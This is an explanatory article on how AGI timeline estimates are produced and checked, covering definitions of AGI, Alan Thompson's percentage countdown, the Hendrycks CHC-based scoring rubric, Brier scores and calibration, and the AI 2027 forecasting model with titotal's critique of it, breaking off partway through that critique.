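# AGI Timeline Estimates and Expert Surveys: How They Are Made and How Far to Trust Them

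## What an AGI timeline estimate says and how one could be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of work. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Government officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories now make plans that depend on when AGI will arrive. Many people publish timeline estimates, which give either a year for its arrival or a probability that it will exist by a certain year.

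AGI timeline estimates come from several kinds of source. A countdown is a running percentage that shows how far its author thinks developers have come toward AGI. A dated forecast is an estimate by one person or a small team, made by judgment or with a model, of the year AGI will arrive or the probability that it will arrive by a given year. In a researcher survey, a large, defined population, such as people who have recently published on AI, answers a fixed set of questions. In an expert panel, the same people answer questions repeatedly, which shows how their views change. A forecasting platform is a website where anyone can enter and revise predictions, which the operator combines and later scores.

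### Progress, probability and date

"AGI is 90% complete", "AGI has a 90% chance by 2035" and "the median year for AGI is 2040" are three different claims. A completion percentage is the share of some list of abilities that today's systems already have. A 90% chance by 2035 is how strongly a forecaster believes AGI will arrive by then. A median year is the year by which a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

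In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) express progress toward AGI as an explicit percentage, which is unusual. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, weight each at 10%, and test AI systems on tasks adapted from human psychological tests. A score of 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. These totals are a poor basis for predicting when a system will reach 100%, because both models scored zero on one of the ten abilities, the long-term storage of new memories. A straight line through the totals reaches 100% in about 2028, but a line through the memory scores stays at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that a system with a total of 90% and a zero on memory storage would be severely limited. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario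 Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, that a system that beats humans in 80% of domains may be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contain.

The percentage also depends on the averaging rule. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines the ten GPT-5 scores in several ways. The ordinary mean, which lets high scores offset low ones, is 58%, a point above the published total. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 16%. The harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more influence, is 0%. Fourati prefers an average over the whole range of rules from harmonic to ordinary, which gives 24%. The 16% is partly an artifact of a tiny positive number that Fourati substituted for zero, since any zero score would make the geometric mean zero.

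None of these figures comes with a date. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a web page maintained by the AI consultant Alan Thompson, stood at 99% in November 2026, but it gives neither a year nor a probability for the last percent. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a profile of ten mental faculties instead of a single total. Each faculty gets a percentile, the share of a human sample that the system outperforms, so a 90 here means something different from a 90 on the other measures.

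A probability of AGI is meaningful only with a date. For example, an older report, Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, gives a central estimate of about an 8% chance that someone develops AGI by the end of 2036. Other assumptions that its author finds plausible yield probabilities from 1% to 18%. The 8% doesn't measure how much of the work is finished.

### The curve behind a median year

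A full forecast gives, for each year t, the probability F(t) that AGI arrives in or before that year. Statisticians call this function a cumulative distribution. It can rise or stay flat but never fall, since anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. Someone who gives AGI a 90% chance by 2035 therefore cannot consistently give 2040 as their median, the year by which the probability first reaches 50%.

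The table shows two invented forecasts.

| AGI by the end of | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | under 1% |
| 2035 | 32% | 5% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 62% | 90% |
| 2050 | 70% | 98% |
| 2075 | 90% | over 99% |

Forecast A gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Forecast B also gives 50% by 2040, but almost no chance by 2030. A newspaper would report both as "AGI in 2040", although they differ greatly for someone deciding what to prepare for by 2030. They differ as much about later years, since A leaves a 30% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2050. Part of that 30% may be the chance that AGI never arrives, in which case A's cumulative probability levels off below 100%. A forecaster who thinks AGI is probably impossible has no median year.

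The median is not the most likely date either. In forecast A, the most likely five-year period is 2031 to 2035, with a probability of 22%, and it ends five years before the median.

A forecaster's median also moves later as years pass without AGI. Suppose 2030 ends without AGI and forecaster A has learned nothing else. The 10% A gave to the years up to 2030 is ruled out, so the 40% A gave to 2031 through 2040 is now 40 out of the remaining 90, or 44%, and the median moves to about 2042. A forecaster whose date moves two years later may therefore not have changed any opinion about AI.

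### What has to happen

Readers can't interpret a timeline estimate until the forecaster has said what event it refers to. "Better than the average human", for example, doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definitions, using the same evidence from 2024 and 2025 each time. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance, but failed under definitions based on a psychological test profile or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. There was too little evidence on replaced labor to judge it under an economic definition. One person did all the scoring, so another assessor might reach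 different verdicts.

Definitions of AGI differ in whom they compare the machine with. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes "Levels of AGI" that rank a system by the share of adults it matches: the 50th percentile for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert", the 99th for "Exceptional", and above everyone for "Superhuman". It counts only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system with "Competent" surgical knowledge must match the median surgeon, a much higher bar than "average human" suggests. Burnell and colleagues would instead use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from researcher surveys, is stricter than either because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

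Definitions of AGI also differ in the range of tasks they cover. Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both leave out physical skills. Thompson's countdown requires them, and in November 2026 the item that kept it from 100% was a robot assembling flat-pack furniture, which would not matter under a definition limited to mental tasks. The wording also matters, because an AI that could never do a few of the tasks could still meet a definition that requires "most tasks" but not one that requires "every task".

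The last difference between definitions is whether AGI must be in use or only feasible. Morris and colleagues think a demonstration should be enough, because law, ethics or social resistance can delay use long after the technical problem is solved. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: the capability exists somewhere, products and workflows incorporate it, and it measurably changes the economy or security. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so past gaps may be a poor guide. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

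| Definition | Compared with whom | Which tasks | Feasible or in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | "Humans", no further detail | Most economically valuable work | Unclear, since economic value arises through use |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | Median adult who has the skill | Most mental tasks | Feasible |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten groups of mental abilities | Feasible |
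| *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* | Median human | Mental and physical | Feasible, shown by demonstration |

### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

To check a forecast, someone has to decide whether the event has happened. The published rule for deciding this is called the resolution rule. For many questions, the decision is trivial. For example, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked how full Italy's natural gas storage would be on May 15, 2026. Its users' combined forecast was 54.7%, with a range from 53% to 56%, and the official figure was 54.26%.

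A forecast of AGI needs a longer rule. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of a Metaculus question, lists criteria that a single system must meet, including passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation by text, images and audio in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. Any such rule is narrower than the broad idea of AGI. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the Metaculus rule is too strict because it requires general robotic skill, which an AI could lack and still do remote office work or help with research. It also considers the rule too loose, because a system could satisfy it without being capable of long independent projects or new scientific insight, and so be unable to do most remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues suspect that such narrow rules make the dates from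 forecasting platforms earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

Once questions resolve, two measures of quality become available. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply: of all the events given a 70% chance, about 70% occur. The Brier score measures accuracy forecast by forecast. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts, as Brier (1950) set out in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For yes-or-no questions its common form is

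Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability given to event i, and oᵢ equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible result. Take an invented forecaster with four resolved questions:

| Probability given | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Happened | 0.01 |
| 70% | Happened | 0.09 |
| 40% | Did not happen | 0.16 |
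| 20% | Did not happen | 0.04 |

The average is 0.075, much better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to every question. Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect to score 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.30 by reporting 100%, and 0.25 by reporting 50%.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being very informative. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella, and has a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who says 80% on the three wet days and 10% on the seven dry ones gets a better score, 0.019, despite being less well calibrated, since it rained every time the colleague said 80%.

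AGI timeline estimates are hard to check because AGI can arrive for the first time only once, whereas weather forecasters get a new result every day. If one person gives AGI a 90% chance by 2035, another gives it 30%, and 2035 ends without AGI, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.09. Lower is better, so the second person did better. That is some evidence about the two forecasters, but it can't show that the 90% was badly calibrated, since one in ten events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 90% don't happen. Judging calibration would take dozens of comparable forecasts. Splitting one forecast into separate probabilities for many years doesn't provide them, because a single arrival date determines the result for every year.

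A median year on its own is even harder to check. A forecast of "50% by 2040" gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI has arrived by then, so neither outcome can count for or against it. Outcomes can count against a forecaster's 10% and 90% years, but headlines leave those years out.

Checking an AGI forecast can also take a long time. The Metaculus question on a weaker form of AGI, Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020 and can stay open until January 2200 if no system qualifies sooner. Meanwhile, forecasters can build a record on questions that resolve sooner, such as whether an AI will pass a given score on a given test by next year. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Nobody has been able to test whether it does, because no AGI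 forecast has yet been resolved by the arrival of AGI.

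## Countdowns that give AGI as a percentage

Alan Thompson maintains *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* on his consultancy's website, LifeArchitect.ai. The page contains a definition of AGI, the current percentage and a log of the events it is based on. It also advertises his newsletter, The Memo, so attention to the countdown helps his business.

### How Thompson sets the figure

Thompson starts each log entry with a news item he has picked, typically a model release, a research paper or a robot video. He summarizes it, links to the announcement and decides whether it brings AGI closer. If he considers it merely relevant, he usually labels it "INFO" and gives no percentage. Otherwise he enters a percentage, which may be higher than the last one or the same. From January to June 2026, for example, he logged six items at 97%, and only the first raised the figure. He doesn't publish weights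 for the different abilities or an error range, and the figure never goes down in the log.

Thompson gives 20% for August 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. The page's suggested citation begins in 2020, so he probably chose that number in hindsight. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 brought the figure to 30% in 2020. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could play video games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, brought it to 39% in May 2022. GPT-4 brought it to 48% in March 2023. The figure was 64% at the end of 2023, 88% at the end of 2024 and 96% at the end of 2025, and it has been 99% since September 2026.

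In July 2026, Thompson raised the figure from 97% to 98% after Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a set of models that can control a whole humanoid robot. He lists its success rates, including 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 44% for tying a trash bag. He explains that such movements are the core of assembling IKEA furniture, one of his tests of physical skill, and that 36% is less reliable than a median human. He doesn't explain why this progress is worth one point rather than three or none. A month earlier, he had left the figure at 97% when he logged T-Rex, a robot-hand system with a sense of touch that succeeded 65% of the time on 12 delicate tasks, 30 percentage points better than its strongest rival.

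Thompson has raised the figure by different amounts for similar achievements. In January 2024, Thompson added one point when DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved geometry problems at close to the level of a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Thompson added another in July 2024, when two DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard on the full contest. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google did better, reaching gold-medal standard, but the figure stayed at 94%. By contrast, Thompson raised it to 97% for a plan by Google and Boston Dynamics to combine Google's robot models with the Atlas humanoid.

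### Points gained per year

The table shows how much Thompson's figure changed in each year since 2021. The last column shows the points gained that year as a share of the points still missing at the start of it.

| Year | Start | End | Points gained | Share of the missing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30% | 31% | 1 | 1% |
| 2022 | 31% | 39% | 8 | 12% |
| 2023 | 39% | 64% | 25 | 41% |
| 2024 | 64% | 88% | 24 | 67% |
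| 2025 | 88% | 96% | 8 | 67% |
| 2026, to November | 96% | 99% | 3 | 75% |

The number of points added each year peaked in 2023 and has since dropped by almost nine-tenths, but the share of the remaining gap closed each year has never fallen. Both patterns come from the same log, and neither is evidence of how fast AI is improving. The scale ends at 100, so a year that began at 88% could add at most 12 points, however much AI improved. A point also doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, so points added in 2023 can't be compared with points added in 2026.

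In December 2024, Thompson raised the figure in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* from 84% to 88% in response to OpenAI's o3. The results he listed included 25.2% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, he logged OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, but left the figure unchanged. He was waiting for progress on robot dexterity, the senses and learning from experience. The countdown's small steps in 2026 therefore don't measure progress in AI as a whole, because they leave out this gain in mathematics.

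### The scale against its own rules

Thompson gives two definitions of AGI. The first is a machine that performs at the level of an average (median) human. The second, which he calls "slightly stricter", is a machine that understands the world at least as well as "any human, in practically every field", and can also act in it through a body. The second is much stricter than the first, because matching any human in a field means matching the field's experts. On the same page, Thompson sets the bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) at matching human experts in almost any field. His stricter AGI is therefore at least as hard to reach as his superintelligence.

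The evidence Thompson has used doesn't fit the median human well. In December 2023, he raised the figure from 56% to 61% for Google's Gemini Ultra, citing its ability to handle images, audio and video, and its score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The same entry lists the average human score on MMLU as 34.5%, which he labels AGI, and the expert score as 89.8%, which he labels ASI. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4%, so by his own labels AI had passed the AGI level on this exam before Gemini Ultra appeared. The o3 entry has the same problem. In it, he quotes Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, on the FrontierMath questions, which Gowers had no idea how to solve and a median human couldn't solve either.

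By July 2025 Thompson was applying the median standard more consistently. When xAI's Grok 4 set new records on expert-level exams, he wrote that the figure would not change until there were further "average human-like capabilities". That is a sensible reading of his first definition, but it also means that many of the points he awarded for exam results in 2023 and 2024 should not have counted. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions on which nine people without special training had averaged 83.7%. For almost two years, ordinary people had beaten every leading model on this test. Thompson wrote that he knew of no remaining public text-only benchmark on which average humans reliably did better. This is the kind of evidence that should count under his first definition, but he left the figure at 98%.

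He also published milestones for parts of the scale. Around 50%, AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, with an emphasis on truthfulness. Around 60%, a language model should control an autonomous robot that can move and handle objects. Around 80%, a robot should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house, find what it needs and make a cup of coffee, a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

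The figure reached 50% in June 2023 with an entry on a Harvard method for making a model's answers more truthful, which is at least related to the milestone. But truthfulness was still a weak point more than two years later. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Thompson's log fits the 60% milestone a little better. By the time Gemini Ultra took the figure past 60%, he had logged several robots that used language models, though Gemini Ultra itself was not a robot.

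Thompson's countdown was supposed to reach 80% when a robot could make coffee in an unfamiliar house, but written tests took it past that point. In September 2024, he raised the figure from 76% to 81% because OpenAI's o1 had answered all of his own test prompts correctly and done very well on science and general-knowledge exams. In the same month, he logged a video of 1X's humanoid NEO making coffee in an unfamiliar house and called it "the Woz AGI test". He put a question mark after the part about finding the tools, marked the entry as information only, and did not change the figure because of it.

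The conditions for 100% have changed too. In February 2025, Thompson wrote that the countdown would reach 100% as soon as multimodal models and humanoid bodies came together. Later that month he logged Helix, a model that ran onboard Figure's humanoid robots and let them pick up objects they had never seen, and he raised the countdown from 88% to 90%. By September 2026 he was listing gaps in embodiment, sensory grounding and "adaptive learning", a system's ability to keep learning while in use. Adaptive learning isn't in the 50–80% milestones or in his list of what a median human can do. It may well be reasonable to require it of AGI, but adding it late means that 90% under the present conditions is a different claim from 90% in early 2025.

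That list describes the median human of 2024 and 2025 as a 30-year-old woman from India who speaks two languages, scores about 1050 on the SAT, an American college-admissions test, and can assemble IKEA furniture. A table next to it shows which abilities AI had in each year. IKEA assembly appears to be ticked for 2026, but Thompson wrote in the July 2026 log entry that the test "remains open", and in November it was the item keeping the figure at 99%. Both would make sense if the tick means that a robot has done it once, while passing the test in the log means doing it as reliably as a person. Thompson doesn't state what success rate would count as passing.

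### Dates that readers drew from the curve

Thompson gives no date for 100%, but in 2023 several readers calculated dates from his log, and he posted the results. Two came from GPT-4, which a reader, Dennis Xiloj, asked to extrapolate from the milestones. Another reader got a third by fitting a polynomial curve, and the fourth came from a reader's chart.

| Made in | Method | Predicted date of 100% | Thompson's figure on that date |
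|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | July 18, 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | Polynomial curve | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | Reader's chart | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | January 26, 2025 | 88% |

All four dates have passed without the figure reaching 100%. The December 2023 forecast was the most recent and used the most data, but it was the furthest off. The figure had risen by eight points that month, and an extrapolation that gives weight to recent entries produces an early date after such a rapid rise.

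Extending the figure in a straight line does no better at predicting when it will reach 100%. At the end of 2023 it was 36 points short and had risen by 25 points in a year, a rate that would bring it to 100% in about June 2025. The same calculation gives mid-2025 when made at the end of 2024, and mid-2026 when made at the end of 2025. As long as the yearly increases shrink along with the gap to 100%, the projected date will stay a few months away.

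These were forecasts of Thompson's future judgments. If he had awarded six more points by July 2025, GPT-4's first date would have been correct, even with no difference in what any machine could do.

### What a dated log does well

Every criticism so far relies on evidence that Thompson published. Many commentators say that AGI is near without leaving a record of what they thought a year earlier. Thompson's entries are dated, most link to the original announcement, and many explain why the figure did or didn't move. In April 2026, for instance, he logged a method from ByteDance and Peking University that lets a language model adjust some of its own internal settings while in use. He called it a stepping stone that fell short of the general breakthrough needed to add another percentage point.

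Thompson also seems to leave old percentages unchanged. A March 2025 copy of *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* gives the same percentages for October 2023 to March 2025 as the page did in November 2026. He has made small changes to the entries, removing a November 2023 note that dismissed a rumor about an OpenAI project and adding a December 2024 item about a device that analyzes smells, but neither affected the percentage. He marked his revision of one older entry, on GPT-4o, as an amendment.

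He also does not raise the figure whenever someone famous announces that AGI has arrived. In 2026 he logged such statements, all marked as information, from Mark Gubrud, who first used the term; Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA; and the computer scientists Ali Ghodsi and Paul Graham.

Thompson tracks superintelligence with a checklist, which avoids some of the countdown's problems. *Alan's ASI checklist (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024) lists 50 events, from the first major new mathematical proof by an AI to faster-than-light travel, and marks each as not achieved, partially achieved or achieved. Unlike a percentage, these marks can't be mistaken for a measure of distance. Thompson wrote the list before most of the evidence came in, and he names the relevant item in each new log entry, so a reader can dispute one verdict without disputing a total. He still has to judge what counts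 as "major", and his entries from March 2025 to March 2026 all record partial achievement, including several for new proofs.

### A scale with published parts

Unlike Thompson, Hendrycks and colleagues publish the components of their percentage. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. The table shows each model's score out of 10 for each broad ability in the definition.

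| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
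| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has parts with their own weights. The ten points for reasoning, for example, are four for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know or believe, one for planning and one for working out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on the unstated rule. In long-term memory retrieval, both models got four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for avoiding invented facts.

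Hendrycks and colleagues provide no official set of questions. They specify the tasks, give examples and expect people to grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. One reason is that AI companies sometimes train models on material very similar to a well-known test, so an evaluator should rephrase the questions or use new ones. Another is that a model can do well on a particular dataset without having the ability the dataset was meant to measure. This approach gives graders some discretion, so two of them may give the same model different scores.

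The weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth. As a result, planning counts for one point in a hundred, the same as judging simple patterns in music or moving a mouse pointer quickly. Few people would consider those equally important to general intelligence. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the score because its parts are public, which isn't possible with Thompson's 99% because it has no parts to reweight. For example, if long-term memory storage counted twice as much as each of the other abilities, GPT-5 would score 52% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 would score 25% instead of 27%.

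### Why GPT-4 is at 48% on one scale and 27% on the other

Thompson's figure was 48% when GPT-4 came out, while Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 27%. The gap is wider for later models. Thompson's figure was 94% when GPT-5 was released in August 2025, but he compares GPT-5's score with the 88% he gave when o3 appeared, because he regards o3 as the comparable model behind GPT-5's slower "thinking" mode.

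The scores differ partly because Hendrycks and colleagues graded one model at a time, whereas Thompson keeps a running total for the whole field, including robots unrelated to GPT-4. The GPT-4 they tested could neither see nor hear, so it lost 20 points. With those abilities left out of the scoring, it would have earned 27 out of 80, or 34%, still well below Thompson's 48%.

Thompson criticized the new definition on his countdown page in October 2025. His first objection is that it compares AI with the wrong person. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient, well-educated person who has mastered all the tested abilities, but Thompson argues that AGI has always meant the median human. He thinks the higher standard moves the goalposts just before AI reaches them.

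The objection explains little of GPT-5's score, though it has some force, since a median adult would probably not get full marks for calculus. GPT-5 lost 43 points, and only one of them was in general knowledge, reading and writing, or mathematics, the areas where education matters most. It lost the other 42 in memory, reasoning, perception and speed. The ten points for long-term memory storage cover tasks such as remembering a grocery list or the name of someone met yesterday, which people manage without much education. A lower standard would raise the score somewhat, but it wouldn't turn 57% into 88%. Thompson's own stricter definition, which refers to "any human", also sets a higher standard than a well-educated adult.

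His second objection is that CHC theory is highly controversial. Thompson, who has done postgraduate research in gifted education, cites a 2019 critique that called for annulling the "unhappy marriage" of the models CHC combines. He also quotes Kevin McGrew, a leading proponent of CHC and a co-author of the AGI definition, as saying that general intelligence as a single factor is a statistical artifact. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and refer readers to work on its limitations.

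The dispute over whether intelligence has a single general factor affects the total score, but not the finding that GPT-5 couldn't store new memories. If general intelligence isn't a single quantity, adding up ten abilities gives a convenient summary of a test but doesn't measure anything. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves advise reporting the ten scores alongside the total.

The theory's evidence comes from people, which may be a harder problem than any Thompson raises. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits will usually do well on other memory tasks, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a short test. But a machine may pass the same test and fail at everything the test normally predicts. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by testing many narrow abilities and by treating success on a dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient. They can't remove it, because nobody has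 shown that machine abilities group together as human ones do.

The third objection is that the definition leaves out the body. Thompson argues that an intelligence that can't physically interact with the world isn't general. A reader had objected that the physicist Stephen Hawking lost the use of his body without becoming less intelligent. Thompson answered that Hawking had two decades of full physical experience before that, and that the main IQ tests for children include handling blocks and other objects. Hendrycks and colleagues say they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors.

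The omission was their decision and doesn't follow from the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the definition with McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities. The definition excludes six physical or sensory abilities on that list, including smell, touch and the sense of movement. A scale built on all 16 would satisfy Thompson's third objection but rely even more on the theory he rejects in his second. Whether AGI needs a body is a question of definition, and the answer should depend on what the estimate is for. The ability to assemble furniture matters to someone planning for automation in warehouses and care homes, but can be ignored when planning for office work.

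Thompson also complains that the authors are biased, particularly one at New York University who has long criticized AI. He doesn't identify any score that this bias changed, though he could have, because the scores are published. Anyone who thinks GPT-5 deserved more than four points for vision can name the task and show the model doing it.

### What a fixed rubric settles

The main advantage of a rubric is that its standards are written before the next model exists. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that definitions based on psychological tests hold the threshold in place, because their list of abilities comes from a source that the person making a claim about AGI cannot revise. He finds the rest of these definitions less stable, since people can still choose how to adapt human tests to machines, what weights and memory conditions to use, and how to combine scores. A rubric therefore only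 partly limits its authors' choices. Its examples are also limited to English and reflect one culture.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd suspects that even an AI that scores 100% could fall short of AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. He mentions several tasks requiring sustained effort that the models available in early 2026 were weak at, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom. The definition includes planning and memory, but the tests for them use short tasks.

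A rubric also helps track progress only if someone keeps applying it. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the center launched a public dashboard in late 2025 that tracks the industry's overall progress on this scale. Todd did not score GPT-5.4, but he expected it to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, when run with software that lets it work as an agent. He highly doubted that it would reach 100%. Thompson's countdown is much more up to date, which is an advantage of a method that requires only one person's opinion.

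Separate scores let readers look for evidence on a particular weakness. Thompson raised his figure from 95% to 96% in November 2025 for Nested Learning, a Google research design for models that keep learning while in use. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes a test of a similar ability in existing models. The testers had models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly, and by July 2026 had found little evidence that the models learned from experience. This doesn't contradict the Google result, which concerned a new design, but it suggests that a promising paper should not count as much as a working ability. A single total can't record that distinction.

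In October 2025, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Laura Hiscott used the separate scores to work toward a date. They went through the abilities on which GPT-5 had lost many points and asked what kind of advance each would need. They thought ordinary engineering would probably be enough for most of them. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. On a test of intuitive physics, the best models did only slightly better than chance, but they expected that to improve as models improved in general. The exception was long-term memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024.

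Khoja then estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note later added to his piece with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the same forecast. The threshold is well chosen, because a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory, but a score above 95% requires more than half of the memory points. The rubric defines the event but doesn't imply when it will happen, so the probabilities are Khoja's own judgment.

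## Dated forecasts by one author or a small team

Khoja estimated two probabilities directly from a list of missing abilities. Other forecasters calculate a date from a few stated inputs, such as how fast AI is improving and how good it has to become. Anyone who doubts an input can change it and see how far the date moves.

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The blogger Scott Alexander helped write it, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* he credits the others with the forecast. The story's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, according to Lifland in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland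 on AI 2027* (2026). By the time the story came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

### The model behind *AI 2027*

The team supported the story with a forecasting model. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed its code and write-up in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). According to titotal, the model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, used two methods to estimate when it would arrive.

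The simpler method uses data from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures how long people take to complete its test tasks and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, called the AI's 80% time horizon. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic judged that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland chose 10 years.

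At 2,000 working hours a year, 15 minutes has to double about 10 times to reach Jurkovic's threshold and about 16 times to reach Lifland's. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the waits are 45 and 73 months. But the forecasters also gave about a 40% probability to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

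which gives about 29 and 37 months. On this curve, an eightyfold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by only eight months, compared with 28 months on the steady one. The full model also added some time for the AI to become cheap, and sped up progress as AI began to help with AI research.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds the time needed to close several remaining gaps, such as working with more complicated software. The forecasters estimated each gap directly, and with their median inputs the gaps add up to about two years.

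### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal's main target was the faster curve. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months. Neither the starting point nor the threshold then matters much. As titotal points out, an AI with a time horizon of one nanosecond would still pass a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tried something similar in the full simulation, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The first version of the model also treated the 10% as certain, and its write-up gave no measurement to support it.

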